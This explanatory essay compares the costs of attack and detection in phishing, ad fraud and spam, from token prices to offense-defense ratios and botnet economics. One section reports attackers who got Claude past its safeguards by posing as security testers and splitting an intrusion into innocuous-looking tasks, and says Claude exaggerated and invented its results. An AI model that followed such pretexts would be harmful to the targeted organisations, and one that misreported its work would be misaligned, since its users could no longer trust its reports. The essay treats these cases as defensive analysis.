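# The cost of attack and the cost of detection when AI does both

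## Automated attackers, automated monitors and marginal cost

Email, payment systems, advertising platforms and public software projects are channels, meaning services open to outsiders that their owners have to monitor for fraud and intrusion. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work of both attacking and monitoring these channels. Attackers use large language models, programs that generate text and computer code on request, to write scams and probe software for weaknesses. Defenders use the same kind of model, along with older statistical software, to pick out scams and probes from ordinary traffic. Both sides pay for this work, and which defences are worth running depends in large part on how much one more attack costs compared with detecting it.

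Gmail is the largest case. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that it has more than 2.5 billion users and that Google added a language model trained on phishing, spam and malware to its defences. Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to obtain a password or a payment, and malware is malicious software. Wen reports that the new model alone blocked 20 percent more spam than before. Some of the mail that such filters now receive is fraud written with the help of another model.

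Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes an example that the company caught on 18 August 2025. The attackers had taken over a small business's mail account and were using it to send what looked like a notice of a shared document. The attachment was an image file named to look like a six-page PDF. It contained a small program disguised as a long string of business words such as "revenue" and "shares", which turned back into working instructions when the recipient opened the file. The program sent the browser to a page with a security check and then, Microsoft expects, to a fake sign-in page. Microsoft analysed the code with Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. The analysis indicated that a language model was the likely author, because the code had wordy names, generic comments and far more structure than the job needed. This is one AI system's estimate about another's output,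 so AI authorship is likely but not confirmed. Microsoft's mail filter, which also uses machine-learning models, blocked the campaign on other grounds. The sender had addressed the message to the sending account itself and hidden the real recipients, and the link led to a web domain with a record of phishing.

Somebody paid to write that file, and Microsoft paid to stop it. Microsoft also paid to inspect the harmless messages sent to the same customers that day, because a filter has to check all mail to find the malicious messages. It is unclear whether this will stay affordable as AI makes both attacks and inspection cheaper. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI threatens to tip it completely. They also outlined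 several ways AI might help defenders instead, and called all of this speculation.

### What a monitor does, and what prevention does instead

A monitor scores each item (a message, a login, a payment, a piece of code) by comparing it with the signs of past attacks or of ordinary use. It flags items that score above a threshold, and the operator then blocks them, holds them, or passes them on for a slower, more thorough check. In a cascade, a cheap check examines every item and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. Gmail works this way. Wen explains that when its existing defences flag a message as risky, a second model uses hundreds of signals to select a response. Google also delays fewer than one message in 2,000, on average, for a stricter phishing analysis.

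A monitor can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, such as a real invoice that lands in the spam folder. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so an operator who wants fewer of both errors needs a better monitor, which may well be more expensive.

Monitoring leaves a weakness in place and tries to detect its use, while prevention removes the weakness or what the attacker stood to gain. Microsoft recommended both after the August campaign. Rechecking a link when a user clicks it is monitoring. Moving staff to phishing-resistant sign-in is prevention, because the user's device proves its identity only to the genuine site and a fake page has no usable password to collect. The cost of filtering grows with the number of messages, while new sign-in equipment costs roughly the same however many phishing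 messages arrive.

Prevention and inspection sometimes overlap. Google checks the identity of people who want to advertise, and its *Ads Safety Report* classes that check as prevention, though it is also an inspection. The check is done on the advertiser, whereas a filter inspects every ad.

### Automation on both sides

The best-known intrusion run largely by AI came to light in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built its operation around Claude Code, an agent based on Anthropic's language model Claude. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of steps towards a goal. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Their software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked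 legitimate individually, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence that ended in a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, mostly to read the findings and approve the next step. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything it claimed, just as defenders have to check alerts that may be false.

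A year later the practice had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it among state services, criminals and lone individuals, though Anthropic warns that it chose the cases because they were notable and that they are not typical misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents register web domains, send phishing mail and watch for victims who fell for it. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If so, they altered and rebuilt it until the detections stopped. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group's targets included more than 20 organisations.

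Google's advertising business runs one of the larger AI monitors. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, which refers to Google's family of language models, reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million accounts. Scams accounted for 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts. Older systems looked for keywords, while the newer models consider an account's age and behaviour and the pattern of a campaign. By the end of the year, the newer models were reviewing most ads of one common type as they were submitted.

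Google reports that it caught over 99 percent of rule-breaking ads before they ran and cut wrongful suspensions by 80 percent. If the first figure is a share of the 8.3 billion ads, up to 83 million may have run before Google removed them, and nobody can count the ads it never noticed. Google gives no starting figure for the 80 percent cut, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest advertisers still lose their accounts.

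### Fixed, average and marginal cost

In June 2026 Google sued the operators of Outsider, a phishing kit that they rent to other criminals. Google alleges that the operators encouraged customers to have Gemini write the code for a copy of nearly any website "in minutes", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*. The kit rents for as little as $88 a week, according to *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026).

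That rent is a fixed cost, because it stays the same whether the customer sends one message or a million. Suppose that writing and sending each message costs a further tenth of a cent (an invented figure). A customer who sends 10,000 messages in the week pays $88 plus $10, or just under one cent a message on average. At 100,000 messages the bill is $188 and the average falls to about 0.19 cents. The marginal cost, which is the cost of sending one more message, stays at a tenth of a cent. The average cost matters to somebody deciding whether to rent the kit, but once the rent is paid, only the marginal cost bears on whether to send another message.

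A monitor also has fixed and marginal costs. Training Gmail's language model was a fixed cost, and running it on one more message is a marginal one. The cost of human review rises in steps. An extra flagged item costs almost nothing while reviewers have time to spare, but once they don't, handling more items requires hiring someone.

### Paying by the token

Language models have made part of this arithmetic unusually easy to see, because their makers sell them by the token, a small unit of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The customer pays one rate for input, the text that goes into the model, and a higher one for output, the text that comes out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out the sum for its own models. Leaving aside a discount for repeated input, it comes to this:

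charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive flagship model, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest. In October Anthropic matched Luna's price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens with Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for high-volume sorting work (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). The previous Haiku, about a year old, had cost ten times as much per token. But the software developer Simon Willison found that the new model uses about 1.25 times as many tokens for the same text (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), so the same input costs about an eighth of what it did.

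If an attacker uses Luna to write a scam message of 300 words, or about 400 tokens, from 600 tokens of instructions, the input costs $0.00006 and the output $0.0002. A thousand messages therefore cost 26 cents. If a monitor on the same model reads each message along with 1,600 tokens of its own instructions and returns a 50-token verdict, a thousand checks cost 22.5 cents. On Astra, the messages would cost $26 and the checks $22.50. These lengths are invented, and different lengths would change the costs, but anyone who knows the token counts can do the same calculation for either side.

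The cost also depends on how much the model reasons, because many models reason at length before they answer and the customer pays for that reasoning as output. Willison gave Haiku 5.5 the same short request, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, at different effort settings. It cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, about 36 times as much. Agents use even more tokens because they call the model repeatedly. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour programming session on Claude Opus 5, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which costs about 70 cents.

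Discounts also lower costs, but not equally for everyone. A monitor that sends the same long instructions with every message can have the model's maker store them, and on Luna stored input costs a tenth of the normal rate. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait in a batch, which suits a scammer preparing next week's messages. A filter that has to decide before a message reaches the inbox usually can't wait, but a second check after delivery could, and Microsoft does remove some messages at that stage.

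List prices are still only a rough guide to what attackers and defenders pay. Google does not pay retail prices to run Gmail's filter. Criminals whom Anthropic connects with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks at someone else's expense. Token prices also exclude an attacker's other costs, such as domains, phone numbers and the labour of turning stolen data into money.

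### The quantities and their symbols

Writers who compare the costs of attack and detection combine different quantities, sometimes under the same name. Nine quantities recur, and each has a symbol here.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the case of phishing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | attempt cost | what the attacker spends on one attempt, whether or not it succeeds | writing and sending one more message |
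| p | success probability | the chance that an attempt succeeds if no monitor stops it | the chance that a delivered message yields a password or a payment |
| V | attacker's gain | what the attacker keeps from one success after turning it into money | the resale price of a stolen account |
| L | defender's loss | what one successful attack costs the defender | stolen funds, repairs, lost working time |
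| m | inspection cost | what the monitor spends on checking one item, harmless or malicious | running the filter on one message |
| q | base rate | the share of inspected items that are malicious | the share of incoming mail that is phishing |
| d | detection rate | the share of malicious items that the monitor flags | the share of phishing that the filter catches |
| f | false-alarm rate | the share of harmless items that the monitor flags | the share of honest mail that the filter holds |
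| r | review cost | what it costs to resolve one flagged item, by a person or a stronger model | a few minutes of an analyst's time |

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and q is 1 percent, so 100 are phishing and 9,900 are harmless. A filter with a 95 percent detection rate flags 95 of the phishing messages and misses 5. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also flags 99 harmless messages, so 194 messages go to review. The defender pays 10,000m for inspection and 194r for review, and can expect to lose 5pL to the missed attacks. This total excludes losses to the senders and recipients of the 99 harmless messages while their mail is held for review.

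The rate f is the share of harmless items that are flagged, here 99 out of 9,900. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged items that are harmless, which is 99 out of 194, or about half.

V and L differ because victims lose more than thieves gain. A criminal may sell a stolen account for a few dollars and leave its owner with days of repairs. V is also hard to estimate for some attackers. The group that ran Claude against 30 organisations in 2025 wanted intelligence, which has no market price, so any figure for V is a guess at what a government would be willing to pay.

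## What an offense-defense cost ratio compares

The claim that attack is cheaper than defence can mean several things, depending on which costs you compare. Military theorists faced this problem first, and computer security researchers inherited their vocabulary and disputes. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars of cyber conflict appear to lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, but have reached no consensus.

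### Armies and territory

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked how many dollars a state has to spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, which makes its neighbours feel less safe and arm too. If offsetting a dollar of attack takes less than a dollar of defence, each state can protect itself without setting off that spiral. If it takes more, a state that wants to be safe has to outspend its rivals or prepare to attack them first.

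Critics later complained that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance between offence and defence, and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered by defining the balance as a ratio. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio favours the defender. If a country has $10 billion of defences and an invader would need $30 billion of forces to beat them, the ratio is 3.

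The two definitions can favour different sides. Suppose the same country spends another $1 billion and the invader can offset it with another $500 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is then 30.5 to 11, or about 2.8, which still favours the defender. Jervis's measure favours the invader, because 50 cents of extra spending on attack now offsets an extra dollar spent on defence.

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio also depends on a single outcome, the capture of territory. A phishing gang makes thousands of attempts and can profit from a few successes, so anyone who applies the ratio to online crime first has to decide what counts as winning.

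### Nitze's test for missile defence

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, applied the question about the next dollar to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles that began after a speech by Reagan in 1983. In a Philadelphia address on 20 February 1985, titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace" (State Department, *Editorial Note*), Nitze said that a defence should be deployed only if it worked, could survive an attack on itself and was "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes his explanation of the third condition, which was that adding defences had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add missiles to overcome them. Otherwise the Soviet Union could respond to each new interceptor with a cheaper new missile, and the defender would be bound to lose the resulting arms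 race.

The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a presidential directive of 30 May 1985, made the test official policy. It required that additional offensive arms cost more than the additional defences needed to defeat them, and called this "much more than an economic argument" because the aim was to change what the Soviet Union chose to build. According to Costlow, Nitze added countermeasures to the attacker's side of the comparison in 1986, so that keeping the defence effective had to cost less than the attacker would spend on countermeasures and extra missiles. These countermeasures have a close parallel in the malware that AI agents rebuilt until security products stopped detecting it.

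Supporters of the programme disliked Nitze's criteria. The retired general Daniel Graham, quoted in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, thought Nitze had added them to kill the programme. William Burns, a general who had worked with Nitze, replied that they were meant to prevent only an early and imprudent deployment. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), calls the criteria common sense but says the ambitious national defences hawks wanted could not meet them.

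Costlow, who used to work on missile defence policy at the Pentagon, objects that the test leaves out the value of what is being defended. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads headed for its cities, he argues, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. He adds that the United States buys other weapons that fail the test, such as a $13 billion aircraft carrier that a far cheaper weapon could probably sink. The carrier is a weaker example because it compares the price of a whole ship with the price of one weapon, while Nitze compared the cost of the next unit of defence with the cost of the next unit of attack. But the warhead example is enough to show that a defence can fail Nitze's test and still be well worth buying.

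Costlow notes that Nitze's test also assumes the attacker knows how the costs compare and has the money and the will to keep adding missiles. Online criminals only partly fit these assumptions. A scammer can add messages far more easily than the Soviet Union could add missiles, but cares about whether another message will make money and has no reason to care what the filter costs Google.

### Counting value as well as cost

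Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries in terms of the value of each side's operation, offensive or defensive, minus its cost. She considers sweeping claims about cyberspace as a whole misguided because the balance depends on the skills and technology of the organisations involved.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged machinery at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. A Belfer Center policy brief based on her article concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. It adds that physical sabotage is often more expensive to achieve than to prevent, and attributes attackers' apparent advantage elsewhere mostly to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. Stuxnet is one operation, with costs that outsiders have to estimate,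 and is weak evidence about scams. Slayton finds that attackers lose some of their advantage when they move from information networks to physical targets, but most of the crime in question stays on the networks.

Her two differences are easy to write in the symbols already introduced. Let h be the handling cost, meaning the average cost of inspecting one item and of reviewing it if the monitor flags it:

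h = m + r × [qd + (1 − q)f]

If reviewers judge every flagged item correctly, then:

attacker's net gain per attempt = p(1 − d)V − a

defender's net gain per item inspected = qdpL − h

The attacker and the defender can both have positive net returns. For example, a scam can be profitable while the filter against it is also worth running. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which side is winning.

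### Five ratios

The simplest comparison is the **unit-cost ratio**, a ÷ m, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the cost of one inspection. In the earlier example on GPT-6 Luna, a thousand phishing messages cost 26 cents and a thousand checks cost 22.5 cents, so the ratio is about 1.16, and it is the same at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If both sides use the same model at the same prices, a general price cut does not change the ratio, and only the amount of text each side needs can change it.

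The **outcome-cost ratio** compares what each side pays for a result. The attacker pays a ÷ [p(1 − d)] for each success, because only a share p(1 − d) of attempts get past the monitor and succeed. The defender pays h ÷ (qd) for each attack stopped. The two results differ because most of the stopped attempts would have failed anyway. If one delivered phishing message in a hundred succeeds, a filter has to stop a hundred messages, on average, to prevent one theft.

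Jervis's question and Nitze's test both concern the **marginal ratio**, which is the number of extra successes the attacker's next dollar would buy divided by the number the defender's next dollar would prevent. If a monitor faces a few more attacks of the same kind, the attacker's dollar buys 1 ÷ a attempts, which yield p ÷ a successes when nobody inspects them. Inspecting one of these attempts, and reviewing it if the monitor flags it, costs m + dr on average and prevents dp successes, so the defender's dollar prevents dp ÷ (m + dr) successes. The marginal ratio is therefore (m + dr) ÷ (ad), and a ratio above 1 favours the attacker.

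This ratio can change with how much both sides spend. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* analyses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growth in investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 10 percent, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. At 50 percent the number rises to about 25, and at 90 percent it falls back to about 9. A measurement made at one level of spending may therefore be misleading at another.

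The **break-even ratio** compares the stakes at which each side's activity starts to pay. Setting Slayton's two differences to zero gives a break-even gain of a ÷ [p(1 − d)] for the attacker, which is the cost per success, and a break-even loss of h ÷ (qdp) for the defender. The ratio is the gain divided by the loss, so a value below 1 means the attacker breaks even at lower stakes than the defender. When both sides are after the same pot of money, it is clearer to state each break-even value as the size of the pot. In estimates for smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, the two values differ tenfold.

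The **social-cost ratio** is the total cost to everyone except the attackers, divided by the attackers' revenue. That cost includes monitoring, losses from successful attacks, and harm from false alarms. A well-known estimate for spam is about 100 to 1.

### One case, two winners

The earlier filter inspected 10,000 messages, of which 100 were phishing, and flagged 95 of those along with 99 harmless ones. The prices in this example are invented. Suppose each inspection costs a tenth of a cent and each review costs 50 cents. The defender pays $10 for inspection and $97 to review the 194 flagged messages, for a total of $107. The attacker pays 1 cent a message, or $1 for the 100 phishing messages. One in every hundred phishing messages delivered succeeds, and each success earns the attacker $50 and costs the victim $1,000.

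By the unit-cost ratio the defender is comfortably ahead, because an attempt costs ten times as much as an inspection.

The marginal ratio favors the attacker by about 50 to 1. For another dollar, the attacker can send 100 more messages, which would produce one success if nobody inspected them. The defender spends 10 cents to inspect them and $47.50 to review the 95 that the filter flags. That $47.60 prevents 0.95 of a success, or about $50 per success prevented, and the other five messages still get through. The unit-cost ratio misses this gap because it leaves out review, which is almost all of the defender's cost.

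The defender should still pay the $47.60, because preventing 0.95 of a success saves the victims $950 on average. The filter is a bargain even though it fails Nitze's test, much like Costlow's interceptors. The attacker also makes money, since five of the original 100 messages get through and bring in $2.50 on average, on $1 of spending.

| Ratio | Formula | In the invented case | Question it answers |
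|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-cost | a ÷ m | $0.01 ÷ $0.001 = 10 | Is one automated check cheaper than one automated attempt? |
| Outcome-cost | a ÷ [p(1 − d)] against h ÷ (qd) | $20 against $1.13 | What does each side pay for a result? |
| Marginal | (m + dr) ÷ (ad) | about 50 | Can the defender keep up if the attacker sends more? |
| Break-even | a ÷ [p(1 − d)] against h ÷ (qdp) | $20 against about $113 | At what stakes does each side have reason to carry on? |
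| Social-cost | [h + q(1 − d)pL] ÷ [q(1 − d)pV], plus any harm from false alarms | $157 ÷ $2.50 = about 63 | How much do others pay for each dollar the attackers earn? |

### Harmless traffic, value and who pays

The unit-cost ratio leaves out harmless traffic. On Luna, writing a phishing message costs a little more than checking it. But if only 1 percent of mail is phishing, the defender runs 100 checks for every phishing message, and those checks cost about 87 times as much as writing it. In the invented case, ten times as much honest mail would raise the defender's bill from $107 to about $642 and the break-even loss from $113 to about $675, but the unit-cost ratio would still be 10. The marginal ratio would not change either, because it counts only the additional attacks. It therefore can't show whether the existing monitor is worth its cost.

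None of the first three ratios includes the value at stake. The outcome-cost ratio can be especially flattering to a defender who reports the number of attacks blocked. The defender pays $113 to prevent one theft, but reporting this as $1.13 per blocked message makes it look trivial next to the attacker's $20 per success. Whether $113 is a good price depends on L. The break-even ratio does not contain L or V, but it gives the thresholds to compare them with. Here the attacker's $50 gain is above the $20 threshold and the victim's $1,000 loss is above the $113 threshold, so both sides have reason to continue.

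The social-cost ratio includes both values but is a poor guide to whether a defence is improving. Suppose a better filter catches 99 of the 100 phishing messages at the same inspection cost and with the same number of false alarms. The total cost to everyone but the attacker falls from $157 to $119. The attacker's revenue falls by a larger proportion, from $2.50 to 50 cents, so the ratio rises from 63 to 238. A high ratio suggests it may be cheaper to target attackers' income than to keep bearing the cost of their attacks.

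The first four ratios also combine the defender's costs as if one party paid them all. In practice, the mail provider pays for the filter, the victim bears most of the loss from a successful attack, and the sender of an honest invoice bears the cost when the filter delays it. Suppose the provider in the invented case bears only a tenth of its customers' losses, through refunds and lost business. The filter still prevents $950 of losses, but only $95 of that would have fallen on the provider. Running the filter costs the provider $107, so it would save $12 by switching the filter off.

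## When an attack pays: spam, scams and botnets

The phishing sender in the invented case spent $1 on 100 messages and could expect $2.50 back, although the filter caught 95 of them. Each message costs the sender a, whatever happens to it. It gets past the filter with probability 1 − d, succeeds from there with probability p, and then earns V. One more attempt therefore pays when

(1 − d) × p × V > a

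In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.01 × $50, or 2.5 cents, and the right side is 1 cent. The sender would stop making money once the filter caught 98 percent of messages instead of 95. Those three percentage points are enough because they cut the messages that get through from 5 in 100 to 2, and the sender earns only on those.

The condition leaves out fixed costs, such as the rent of a phishing kit, because another message doesn't add to them. Dividing both sides by V shows how rare success can be, since the share of attempts that succeed only has to exceed a ÷ V. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives rough estimates of 25 cents to $1 for each item of postal advertising, and a little under $80 per million for spam. If a sale earns the sender $50, a 25-cent letter needs one buyer in 200 recipients to break even, while email at $80 per million needs one in 625,000.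 The sender gains by adding any address that meets the condition, so a sender facing a better filter may simply send more. *Spamalytics* cites an estimate that spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day.

### The Storm experiment

Spammers don't publish their financial accounts, and before 2008 there was no well-documented figure for how often spam led to a sale. An IBM employee had claimed that a single spam operation, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely. Kanich and colleagues tested the claim by taking over a small part of the botnet.

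Storm's central servers sent orders to the spamming machines through other infected computers. Any infected computer that outsiders could reach over the internet automatically became one of these go-betweens. The researchers infected eight of their own computers, in a controlled environment, and waited for orders to pass through. They then replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copy of Storm's online pharmacy. People received the same spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, and the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, after removing visits by security companies' automated crawlers, which made up most of the traffic.

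Over 26 days in March and April 2008, Storm's machines received orders to send this pharmacy spam to 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of the messages. The site had 10,522 visits from apparently real people, and 28 of those visitors tried to buy something, in all but one case a male-enhancement product. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses targeted.

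The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, just under $98 each, or $7.86 in revenue per million messages. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on the days when it was active. If Storm had sent the spam continuously, it would have brought in roughly $3.5 million in a year, which is a good business but far less than millions a day.

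A campaign with the same underlying success rate could easily have produced 19 or 40 sales by chance instead of 28, so the revenue is better read as between $5 and $11 per million messages. Some of the 28 might also have backed out before paying. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns, and rates varied widely even within Storm. The botnet also sent messages that posed as electronic greeting cards and asked people to install a program. From just over 120 million of those messages, 541 computers ran the researchers' harmless substitute for that program, a success rate more than fifty times that of the pharmacy spam.

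### Renting a botnet and owning one

A spammer who advertises somebody else's pharmacy keeps a commission, which Kanich and colleagues put at 40 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, the sender's share of the Storm sales was $1,366, or $3.93 per million messages. The sender would have lost money if delivery had cost more than that.

At $80 per million messages, delivery would have cost nearly $28,000, about 20 times the commission. Justin Rao and David Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports a lower market price of $20 to $50 per million. A renter would still have lost heavily, because even at $20 per million, delivery would have cost more than twice the full revenue before the pharmacy took its half.

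Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's operators were also selling the drugs, or at least advertising them. The pharmacy spam and the spam that spread Storm itself went to nearly identical mixes of email providers, and addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers later turned up on the lists for both. An owner doesn't pay the rental price. The main expense is the labour of writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess was about the cost of two or three good programmers. Most of that expense stays the same if the botnet sends another million messages.

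The botnet works this way because it runs on stolen computing power. The owners of the infected machines pay for the hardware, the electricity and the internet connection. Their machines also give the spammer many internet addresses with no record of sending spam, which are hard to buy legally. Mail providers blacklist known sources of spam, so a single powerful server would soon be useless.

*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes the same business from the inside. In August 2010 the researchers obtained 16 servers belonging to operators of another botnet, Cutwail, from the companies that hosted them. An average of about 121,000 infected machines were online each day. Since June 2009 the botnet had tried to send 1.7 trillion messages, and mail servers had accepted 517 billion, or 30 percent. Nearly half of the machines were on at least one blacklist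 within three hours of coming online, and 90 percent within about 18 hours, so the operators needed a steady supply of new ones. The researchers estimate, in a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy*, that growing and maintaining the botnet may have cost between $1,500 and $15,000 on a recurring basis, or about 1 to 12 cents for each machine online. Mail servers accepted 87.7 billion Cutwail messages in under four weeks that summer, so even if the operators had paid $15,000 every week, the machines would have cost about 70 cents per million accepted messages.

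The owner's messages are nearly free only if nobody else would pay to use the botnet. If somebody would pay $80 to send a million messages, an owner who uses that capacity to earn $4 from pharmacy spam gives up $76. Owners would then earn more by renting out the whole botnet and selling no drugs. Kanich and colleagues infer from Storm's behaviour that the rental market was too small and inefficient for that. When infected machines had no paying customer, the owner could still earn something by using them to send pharmacy spam.

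Cutwail's operators found customers. Gizmodo reports that botnet operators typically charged $100 to $500 per million messages, or $10,000 a month for 100 million messages a day. The monthly deal works out at $3.33 per million. Rao and Reiley give the volume as 10 million a day, which would raise the price to $33 per million and put it within their own price range. The larger volume fits better with the Cutwail researchers' estimate, also in Gizmodo, that the operators made a profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million. The 517 billion accepted messages would have brought in $1.7 million at $3.33 per million, and $17 million at $33.

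The choice of price decides whether a renter could have made money on the Storm campaign:

| Price per million messages | Source of the price | Cost of sending the Storm campaign | Result after a 50 percent commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.33 | Cutwail monthly deal, Gizmodo | $1,159 | $207 profit |
| $20 | Rao and Reiley, low | $6,952 | $5,586 loss |
| $50 | Rao and Reiley, high | $17,380 | $16,014 loss |
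| $80 | Kanich and colleagues | $27,807 | $26,441 loss |
| $100 | Cutwail, lowest standard price, Gizmodo | $34,759 | $33,393 loss |

So renters could not profit at ordinary prices, but a large customer on the monthly deal might have roughly broken even. This estimate combines sales from a 2008 campaign with 2010 prices from a different botnet, and the $207 profit is much smaller than the uncertainty that comes from counting only 28 sales.

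Most of Cutwail's customers weren't selling pills. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 16 phishing campaigns, six that spread malware and two that advertised pharmaceuticals. A customer who paid $100 per million emails and had only Storm's pharmacy success rate would need to make about $1,240 from each success to break even. A commission on pills wouldn't cover that, but money stolen from a bank account could.

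### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, which gives the social-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. Their cost estimate included the time people lose to spam that reaches them and what firms spend on servers and filtering. Their revenue estimate relied on the work of researchers who had infiltrated spam operations, such as Kanich and colleagues.

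Both figures are rough. The value of the time people lose depends on how many seconds each junk message takes and what those seconds are worth, and a small change in either shifts the total by billions of dollars. The revenue estimate extrapolates from a few operations to a whole industry. The ratio also compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so it would be higher if it used worldwide costs. None of these problems is likely to account for a hundredfold gap.

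The $20 billion is the cost with filters running, and Rao and Reiley argue that it would have been much higher without them. In 2010, according to a Symantec figure that Stone-Gross and colleagues cite, spam made up about 89 percent of all email, or eight junk messages for every legitimate one. Few people would use an unfiltered inbox with that much spam. The Storm researchers also had the botnet send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. Gmail put about 68 messages per million in the inbox, Yahoo 17 and Hotmail none. If Gmail had caught all spam that well, its users would have seen one junk message for about every 1,800 legitimate ones. The test covered a single campaign over a few weeks, and other spam was probably harder to catch.

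Filters thus kept email usable, but some spammers still made a profit. Filters reduced the sender's revenue per message until spam was profitable only with very cheap delivery, which botnets provided. Other proposals, such as charging for email or blocking spammers' card payments, would change a and V instead.

### Why scam letters are implausible

Pharmacy spam takes almost no work after the message goes out, because the buyer fills in the order form. A letter that claims to be from a dead official's relative with millions to move out of Nigeria takes more, because the scammer may have to write to anyone who answers for weeks before asking for a fee. Most of the work in an attempt goes into those replies.

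Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why the letters are so hard to believe. Of the letters collected on one website, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named some other West African country. The scammers could have claimed to be anywhere, and Nigeria is the country most readers already associate with fraud. Herley argues that this helps the scammers, because an absurd letter puts off people who would have answered a more believable one but realized it was a scam before paying.

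His condition for attacking everybody is that the share of people who would eventually pay must exceed C ÷ (G + C), where C is the cost of working on one person and G is the net profit from one who pays. If 1 percent would pay, G must be more than 99 times C. This is the same break-even condition as before, but without a filter. G is what remains after the cost, so G + C is V, and the condition becomes pV > a.

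When the condition fails, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, and Herley shows that as potential victims become rarer, the number of actual victims falls even faster. Suppose that a success nets nine times what a failure costs, and that the scammer, shown one person who would pay and one who would not, can tell which is which 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the scammer profits most by attacking 82 percent of those who would. If only one in a hundred would pay, that share falls to 34 percent, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on people who won't pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts actual victims by a factor of 24.

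In a hypothetical example, a scammer can send either a plausible letter or an absurd one to the same list, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who eventually pay | 5 | 3 |
| Income | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of labour | $10,000 loss | $5,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes 50 cents | $9,500 | $5,975 |

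The plausible letter brings in more victims, but at $20 a reply the other 995 correspondents cost more than the victims pay. The absurd letter is the better choice until the cost of a reply falls below about $4.20.

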